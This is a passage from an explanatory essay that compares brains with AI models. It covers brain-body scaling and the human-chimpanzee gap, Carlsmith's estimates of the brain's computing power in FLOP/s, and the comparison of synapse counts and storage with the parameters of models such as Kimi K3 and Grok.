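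On such a graph, with both quantities on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is the scaling exponent. The slope can be steep when brains grow while bodies stay much the same. If a lineage's brain tripled while its body became 1.5 times as heavy, the exponent would be log 3 ÷ log 1.5, or about 2.7, compared with less than 1 for mammals in general. The exponent would be the same whether the larger brains worked in a new way or the old one.

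Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested the usual straight line on 1,504 mammal species. They found that a curve fits better:

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) − 0.019 × (log(body mass))²

With logarithms to base 10, the last term lowers the local exponent by about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in body mass. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order, such as primates or rodents. Orders had seemed to scale differently mainly because their animals differ in size, so a difference in slope between orders is weak evidence that they follow different scaling laws.

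The curve does not explain the steep hominid slope, though, because it flattens as bodies get larger and so predicts a shallower slope for animals of our size. Venditti and colleagues also found that relative brain mass changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals on the branch leading to humans, so Sutskever was right that something unusual happened. But the rate was also 21 times the background on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse and 16 times on the branch leading to elephants. These rates include both increases and decreases in relative brain mass, and a high rate does not show that a species became unusually intelligent.

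Human brain growth also continued a trend that Venditti and colleagues trace back more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of the branches in the primate family tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%.

A larger problem for the analogy is that the graph compares brain size with body size, whereas scaling laws in AI describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data or computing power. A body is not a resource that a brain learns from, and the graph has no measure of performance. It can suggest that evolution changed the size of brains relative to bodies, but not how that change affected performance.

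In a 2017 talk, also described in *An observation on self-play*, Sutskever suggested a possible reason for brains to grow. Once the main threat to an individual came from other members of its group, a little extra intelligence would have helped it rise within the group, and each gain would have made the competition harder. He compared this with self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against copies of themselves. He acknowledged with a joke that the idea had little scientific support.

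### Language and accumulated culture

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, accepts that larger brains explain part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees but gives more weight to symbolic language and cumulative technology. A person can learn in an afternoon what earlier generations took centuries to discover, whereas a chimpanzee has to work out most things alone or copy them from a few companions. Vinding calls this a zero-to-one difference and argues that, because a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, an AI could not repeat the step by becoming larger than us.

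Much of today's gap between humans and chimpanzees opened after human brains had stopped growing. Yudkowsky points out that people made all the technological progress in recorded history with essentially the same brains. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of living people. Neither species had farming or writing, and our own species lacked both for most of its existence.

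Comparing apes with young children reduces the effect of accumulated knowledge but can't remove it. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden rewards, judging quantities and choosing tools, the children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as following a gaze or learning a solution by watching someone, the children averaged 74% and the apes about 35%.

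A child of that age already has a brain more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's. If size improved every ability equally, the children should have done better on the physical problems too. But a child's brain is still developing, and many of the apes were older. The social tasks also used human demonstrators, which probably favoured the children. The result is good evidence that humans are specially equipped to learn from other people at an early age, but it does not show that adult humans are no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about physical problems.

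Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cumulative learning more directly in 2012, with a puzzle box whose three stages built on one another and gave increasingly good rewards. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught each other, copied each other's actions and shared rewards, which the chimpanzees rarely or never did.

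Culture helps only if the brain can learn from it. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, carried out about 70% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests in a study from the early 1990s, slightly more than a two-year-old girl given the same requests. But he never learned to speak or build sentences as children soon do. Living in a human culture did not close the gap, so differences between the brains must matter. The reason could be the extra neurons in human brains or the way those brains develop and learn.

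### Other changes along the way

Humans also take much longer to grow up. In 2012 Daniel Miller and colleagues found that myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals along axons, reached adult levels in the chimpanzee cortex at about sexual maturity, but went on developing in humans beyond adolescence. This gives a child more time to learn from others while the brain is still changing. Shulman counts longer learning as part of scale, which is reasonable for AI because developers pay for both larger models and longer training. But it means that the step from chimpanzee to human included longer learning as well as a threefold increase in brain size.

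Some genes found only in humans affect the number of neurons, while others affect their connections. *ARHGAP11B* increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. When researchers added it to marmoset fetuses in 2020, the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. *SRGAP2C* slows the maturing of synapses and lets neurons form more of them. Mice given this gene had more connections between cortical neurons and were better than ordinary mice at learning to tell sensations apart. The gene appeared about 2.4 million years ago, around the time our ancestors' brains began to enlarge substantially, so we cannot use fossil brain sizes to separate its effects from those of the enlargement.

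Comparisons with two extinct human species come closer to separating the effect of brain size from that of other changes. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 420 ml, the size of an orangutan's. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 ml. By the primate equation, *H. floresiensis* would have had about 8 billion cortical neurons and *H. naledi* about 8 to 11 billion.

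Excavators found stone tools in the same cave as *floresiensis*, some older than any sign of modern humans on the island. If *floresiensis* made them, it did something that no wild orangutan is known to do, although their brains are the same size. Casts of the inside of *naledi* skulls show frontal lobes shaped more like those of larger-brained humans than those of apes. Evidence from both species suggests that some human-like abilities depended more on brain organisation or inherited skills than on brain size.

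This evidence is limited. Stone flaking is much simpler than science or complex language, and nobody can test either species. Burying the dead would be more impressive, but claims that *naledi* did so remain disputed. A small-brained species could also have lost many of its larger-brained ancestor's abilities while keeping the ones that leave traces.

### From human evolution to AI

Even if bigger brains made humans more able, the size of that gain may not show how much ability extra tissue brings. *New report*, Yudkowsky's announcement of his 2013 paper, treats the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Evolution should enlarge a brain only while the benefits of more tissue outweigh the disadvantages. If nothing else changed, growth should stop once the two balanced, so continued growth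 suggests that something increased the benefits or reduced the disadvantages.

Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking gave human ancestors the extra energy a larger brain needs. She estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that separate humans from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need 360 more, and apes already spend much of the day feeding. Language and culture could have made a larger brain more useful, since an animal that can learn more from others benefits more from a larger memory. On either account, brain growth was partly a result of other changes, so it doesn't fully explain what followed.

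In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but those changes had not evolved because they did little for survival. Once the changes became useful, ability could rise quickly. AI developers select for useful abilities throughout development, so they are less likely to leave such easy gains for a later model to make all at once.

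This is a good objection to expecting a sudden jump, but it does not show that larger models will gain little, because developers may still overlook an important ability or fail to measure it. The cultural explanation does not show this either. Language models learn from the written record from the start, so they won't repeat the change from having no accumulated culture to having some, but they could still gain from using that record better or adding to it faster than people can.

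Comparing monkeys with apes helps test the claim that scale alone explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee's brain is 4.8 times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's and has roughly four times as many cortical neurons. Both ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do better than rhesus monkeys on many tests, as we would expect if scale mattered, but they did not develop language or cumulative technology.

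Defenders of scale can reply that these abilities appear only above some threshold, which the human brain was the first to cross. Other explanations, such as a change in how children learn, fit the evidence equally well. A larger brain could have produced large gains in ability, and the general trend among primates makes it likely that size contributed. But only one living lineage developed human abilities, and its brain size, development, genes and culture all changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from size. AI researchers can isolate the effect of size by training the same design at several sizes on the same data.

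## Converting a brain into computing power

When developers train the same design at several sizes, they measure the cost of each in FLOP. To place a brain on that scale, someone has to work out how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compared four methods:

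- The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling.
- The communication method infers computing power from how much information the brain moves around.

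Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. For comparison, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

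### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its axon to its synapses. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, it can nudge the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down. The mechanistic method first counts these arrivals:

arrivals per second = number of synapses × average spikes per second

Carlsmith used a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain, based on about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

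The firing rate is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same connections would carry only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second.

The main argument for a low firing rate is that spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even when he assumed the lowest possible energy use per spike, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrodes often record higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells and miss those that rarely fire. Carlsmith still considered 10 spikes per second possible, which would raise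 the top of his range tenfold.

The next step is to estimate how much arithmetic each spike requires when it arrives at a synapse. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model that. Carlsmith's upper figure was 100 FLOP, to cover this and other complications.

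| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

Two of the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty come from not knowing basic facts about the brain, which better measurements could settle. The other two come from not knowing how much of the brain's detail matters, which is harder to settle because researchers don't know what most of its circuits compute.

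The calculation also assumes that a synapse requires no computation between incoming spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At 1,000 updates per second and 1 FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, so this choice alone can move the estimate above Carlsmith's range.

### The neuron's own processing

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. There are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a simulated neuron may need to check whether to fire hundreds or thousands of times a second, while each synapse receives a spike at most about once a second. The total number of checks may therefore be roughly the same as the total number of spikes received, so this step may add significantly to the computation.

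The computing power needed depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest in the table is a ReLU, a common operation in artificial neural networks that passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich designed his model to reproduce the same firing patterns with much less computation.

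| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Deep network copying a cortical neuron | about 20 million | 1 ms | 20 billion | about 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith took the first and third rows as his limits, so his range for neurons is the same as for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17. He thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models predict the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments. Many of those experiments used cells in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

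Dendrites matter because they can do more than pass signals along. A branch may respond weakly to a few inputs and strongly to many at once. Simulating this need not require much more computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each such nonlinear response takes 10. If only the cell body responds nonlinearly, the neuron needs 1,000 + 10, or 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each combine 100 inputs, it needs 10 × (100 + 10) for the branches and another 20 for the cell body, or 1,120. The branches add about 11%, but they would add far more if a simulation updated them every millisecond and counted synapses only when spikes arrived.

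In work released in 2019 and published in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence that dendrites may be much more complex. They trained artificial neural networks to copy a detailed computer model of one cortical pyramidal neuron, predicting its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. This required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. A single hidden layer was enough when they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, which respond to both chemical signals and voltage, so the complexity came mainly from these receptors.

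Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and the table's total of 2 × 10^21 for the brain uses that same figure for every neuron. But most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with comparatively few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion cortical neurons would give about 3 × 10^20, still 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

He gave this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough, and the brain may not need such exact spike timing. A system can also be hard to predict without doing useful computation, like a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast. The team proposed a better test, which would be to teach a real cortical neuron a task that normally needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits.

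The calculation also has to cover learning, which Carlsmith considered one of its largest uncertainties. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Some changes are also rare, and in adult mice only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concluded that up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike would probably be enough for learning.

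He added nothing for the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals, electric fields and glia, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. Adding the upper figures for synapses, neurons and learning gives 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he rounded down to 10^17 because the inputs were so rough.

### Why the true requirement may be lower

Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip shows how the method can overestimate. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The error arises because many transistors must work together to perform one FLOP.

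Neurons may also work in groups. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can often describe the joint activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons. Some of this redundancy probably protects the brain against unreliable cells, and a computer would not need that protection. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower computing requirement more convincing than those for a higher one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that about 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run an AI with the abilities of an outstanding scientist. He assumes that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 FLOP for each. He expects that programming the brain's learning methods directly, instead of imitating the neurons that carry them out, would further reduce the computation needed, perhaps a hundredfold.

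The V100 example is evidence that such a reduction is possible, but nobody can calculate its size without knowing what those methods are. Learning could also take more computation than Byrnes allows. If each of 10^14 synapses had ten changing quantities that needed updating 100 times a second, at 1 FLOP per update, those updates alone would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Graphics chips reach their rated speed when they multiply large, full grids of numbers, whereas most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment. A chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could therefore run a brain-like program far below its rated speed. Byrnes's figure is plausible, but it depends on a discovery that researchers have not yet made.

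### From the retina to the whole brain

The functional method avoids deciding which details of a neuron matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 on the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before sending them to the brain. About a million nerve fibres carry the results. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on edges or motion in one small patch of the view. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed that the eye does so ten times a second:

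1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are doubtful. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when something expected fails to appear. The scaling is also uncertain. Moravec's ratio depends on a retina of 0.02 g, but Sarpeshkar put its weight at 0.4 g, which would make the brain only about 3,500 times as heavy as the retina. Scaling by neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Depending on the factor used, Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

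Newer models of the retina need far more computation than Moravec estimated. Two deep networks trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells used roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a million cells. These totals are at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. He estimated the computation needed to do part of the retina's job, while the networks reproduce the exact output of its cells. Scaled up to the whole brain in the same ways as his estimate, they imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspected that the networks were larger than necessary, since nobody had looked hard for the smallest that would work.

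Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. An image classifier of the time, EfficientNet-B2, used about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed that fully human performance would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he described the numbers behind them as "very made-up". The results are close to the mechanistic range, but guesses this loose are only weak evidence for it.

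### Energy and communication

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least a certain amount of energy:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

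An ordinary FLOP erases bits. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s using 8-bit numbers, or about 10^19 with current designs for multiplier circuits. But the brain's operations need not resemble FLOPs, and in theory a very complicated computation can erase few bits, so the limit is not a strict ceiling on what a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that the requirement is higher, partly because several experts were confident that the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum.

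The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a connection in a network, and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 such steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they could make. Applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano made a looser comparison and judged that the brain can move information no better than a V100 GPU, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

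These two answers differ by a factor of at least 100. Both depend on the assumption that the brain has the same ratio of computing to communication as a machine, which may be false. Silicon chips separate memory from processing and use much of their time and energy moving data between the two, while a synapse both stores information and processes signals.

### Enough is not the same as necessary

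All of these figures except the physical limit estimate how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer who studied the steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but would learn little about how many fewer a better design might need. Similarly, a machine that performed every human task on 10^12 FLOP/s would show that the brain's way of working was not the most efficient, but the mechanistic calculation could still be correct.

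Brains consist of slow, unreliable cells, grow from a small genome and must fit inside a skull. Engineers do not face these limits, so they may find methods that need less computation. But the brain may use chemical processes that take almost none of its resources and require a lot of computation to imitate on a digital computer.

Simulating a brain also takes more than computing power. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even simulating each neuron with a Hodgkin-Huxley model would take less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a V100 can do. Yet in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know enough about how the cells behave.

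AI developers can work around some of this ignorance by training a system instead of designing it by hand, but training takes much more computation than running the trained system. The image classifier ResNet-152 used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s covers only the computation needed to run a system. It also leaves out memory and the speed of access to it, either of which can limit a machine's performance even when it has ample FLOP/s.

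### The same calculation for an elephant

If computing power estimated this way measured intelligence, it should rank animals sensibly. The elephant is a good test because it has about twice as much cortical grey matter as a human and probably a similar synapse density. The table applies the mechanistic method to the human and elephant cortex, with the same firing rates and FLOP per event for both.

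| Quantity | Human cortex | Elephant cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 195 trillion | 390 trillion |
| Arriving spikes per second | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^16 |
| Neurons | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |
| FLOP/s for neurons | 1.6 × 10^12 to 1.6 × 10^16 | 5.6 × 10^11 to 5.6 × 10^15 |
| Total FLOP/s | 2.1 × 10^13 to 3.6 × 10^16 | 4.0 × 10^13 to 4.5 × 10^16 |

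The estimate for the elephant cortex is higher than that for the human cortex, by a factor of 1.9 with the low figures and 1.2 with the high ones. The gap is smaller with the high figures because neurons account for more of the total, and the human cortex has more of them. Combining the synapse model that needs the least computation with the neuron model that needs the most would make the human estimate nearly three times the elephant's. The ranking therefore depends on a modelling choice unrelated to how well either animal solves problems. Including the rest of the brain would favour the elephant again, since it has three times as many neurons in total as a human.

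The firing rate is the least certain assumption. The rate used here for elephants is the human one, which rests largely on the energy budget of the human cortex. Karbowski's evidence that neurons fire less often in larger brains suggests that the elephant's true rate is lower. If spikes arrived at elephant synapses less than half as often as at human ones, the elephant's synapse-based total would fall below the human one. Estimating the rate properly would require recordings from elephant cortex, or at least measurements of its energy use, because choosing a low rate in order to rank humans first would be circular.

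Even if researchers measured the rate and found it low enough to put humans ahead, the calculation would still count how often signals arrive, not what the brain achieves with them. An epileptic seizure, in which huge numbers of neurons fire together, would raise the count while making thought impossible. At equal firing rates, the calculation would also rank crows far below cattle, as synapse totals do. The method can, however, estimate how large a computer might be enough to run each animal's brain, if someone knew the right program.

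## Comparing synapses with the parameters of AI models

Many people skip the conversion into FLOP/s and treat one synapse as equivalent to one parameter. *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company announced the model in July 2026, a representative likened parameters to the neural connections in a human brain and said that more parameters can raise the upper limit of a model's ability. Taken literally, the comparison implies that a model needs as many parameters as a human has synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15, to do everything a person can.

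Some writers match parameters with neurons instead. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* treats AI models with more parameters as models with more neurons. Under this comparison, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is 33 times as large as a human brain. But synapses are the closer match, because a parameter usually sets the strength of one connection. If we compare parameters with synapses, the human brain is at least 36 times as large as K3.

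### How large current models are

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its size is public. Moonshot's K3 was the largest known open-weight model at its release. Companies rarely state the size of their closed models, but Elon Musk has done so for several versions of Grok. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* gives 1.5 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok 4.5. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), reports that Musk described two models in training in April 2026, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Neither had come out as Grok 5 by early December.

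The other figures in the table come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). The last column divides 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by each model's total number of parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used at a time | Human synapses per parameter |
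|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 to 360 |
| DeepSeek's largest (open) | 1.6 trillion | – | 63 to 630 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 100 to 1,000 |
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | 1.5 trillion | not stated | 67 to 670 |
| Largest Grok in training (closed) | 10 trillion | not stated | 10 to 100 |

Even the largest of these models has only a tenth as many parameters as the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. Developers also don't always make each new model larger. Grok 4.5 is about half the size of the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, while Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters would be double that model's size.

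### Partial use and reuse

K3 and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many of the parameters in such a model belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small network selects a few of these blocks for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 4% of its parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

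*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computation depends on the number of parameters in use, while the amount of knowledge a model can store depends on the total number. Its example is Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Mixtral matches the quality of Llama 2, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters, a result that neither of Mixtral's parameter counts alone would predict.

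Most of a brain's synapses are also idle at any moment. At Carlsmith's firing rates, only 0.1 to 1% receive a spike in any hundredth of a second, so it is fairer to compare synapses with a model's total parameters. Counting only the parameters in use would make the human brain 960 to 9,600 times as large as K3.

A model can also use one parameter in many places, while a synapse is used in only one. For example, a network can detect edges by sliding a filter of 3 × 3 parameters over an image of 100 × 100 pixels, applying the same nine parameters at about 10,000 positions. If every position needed its own connections, as in a brain, the same job would take about 90,000 connections. Steven Byrnes makes this point about the primary visual cortex in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The primary visual cortex has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns of cells,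 each of which handles a tiny part of the view and probably has to learn to detect edges for itself.

Language models reuse parameters too, because they apply the same ones to every token in a text. Counting parameters therefore understates how many connections a brain would need to do the same work, but nobody knows by how much, except in simple cases like edge detection.

### How much a synapse stores

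A parameter often takes up 16 bits of computer memory. To find out how much information a synapse can store, Bartol and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a small block of the rat hippocampus from electron microscope images. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

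The paired synapses were almost the same size, although synapses across the block varied about 60-fold in size. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, so a synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). The estimate comes from only ten pairs in one region of a rat's brain. If it held for every human synapse, the human brain could store 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits.

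Byrnes thinks people have learned far less than that. He guesses that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. Scaling this up to the whole cortex gives 10^11 bits, or 0.001 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. As a check, he calculates that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give about the same total.

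Byrnes suggests that a brain might use a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses compute as well as store. A fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses, whereas a computer can keep one copy and fetch it each time.

In June 2024 Byrnes called his estimate shaky after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He estimated that this text alone came to about 3 gigabytes, possibly much more, and raised his limit for the whole brain tenfold to about 10^12 bits. He also accepted that he had confused how much a brain has learned with how much it could hold. Spare capacity may help learning, for example by letting the brain keep track of many possible explanations until the evidence favours one.

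The AI researcher Jacob Cannell had objected to a draft on other grounds. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell thought that storing human memory in so few bits would greatly increase the computation needed to use it, and doubted that people could be more capable than a language model while knowing 100 times less. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is working out how to do unfamiliar things, which doesn't require much stored knowledge. That is reasonable, but Byrnes's figure still starts from a guess about how the knowledge in 10% of the cortex compares with a language model's.

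The table shows how much the comparison with K3 depends on what is compared. It assumes 16 bits for each of K3's parameters.

| Quantity | Human brain | Kimi K3 | Brain ÷ K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses and total parameters | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 36 to 360 |
| Storage capacity in bits | 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^13 | 10 to 100 |
| Learned information (Byrnes) and K3's capacity, in bits | up to 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^13 | up to 0.02 |

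The last row is biased against the brain, because K3 has surely not filled its capacity with useful knowledge either. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that developers can shrink networks like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by orders of magnitude. But if Byrnes is even roughly right, current models may already have enough capacity to store everything a person knows.

### Matching language areas with language models

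Some of the brain's synapses control muscles, regulate the body or process smells, none of which a language model has to do. Byrnes thinks leaving out such tissue would perhaps halve the computation needed. Halving the number of synapses would still leave 18 to 180 for each of K3's parameters. Sight and hearing are harder to leave out, since K3 also processes images and video.

In 2022 the researcher Beren Millidge dealt with this problem by comparing language models only with the parts of the cortex that specialise in language. The calculation went as follows:

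1. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons.
2. Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which help people produce and understand speech, make up about 3 of the 50 or so areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. Millidge thought this might be slightly high and used 400 to 700 million neurons.
3. At 1,000 synapses per neuron and one parameter per synapse, these areas correspond to a model with 400 to 700 billion parameters.

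Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, so Millidge concluded that language models were already at about human level in language, to within a factor of ten or so.

The figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron is low. With 200 trillion synapses in the cortex, the average is about 12,500 per neuron, and the language areas would correspond to 5 to 9 trillion parameters. These areas are a poor match for what a language model does, too, because people use much more of their brains to write an essay or follow an argument, and Broca's area also helps control the movements of speech.

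Millidge's own figures for hearing suggest that the match in language was partly luck. The auditory cortex takes up about 7% of the cortex, which by the same method corresponds to 700 billion to 1 trillion parameters. OpenAI's Whisper came close to human accuracy at transcribing speech with only 1.2 billion parameters. People do more with their hearing than transcribe speech, but the estimate is about 600 to 800 times Whisper's size. For vision, Millidge found that the method predicted models thousands of times larger than those that already recognised and generated images well.

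The estimate is also dated. Millidge estimated that a whole brain corresponds to 10 to 30 trillion parameters, so the largest Grok in training would already be within that range. K3 has at least four times as many parameters as Millidge estimated for the language areas.

### Data and training compute

Gopher's size was already a poor guide to its ability in 2022. That year Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter as large, on nearly five times as much text, and it did better on most tests. They had trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

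loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

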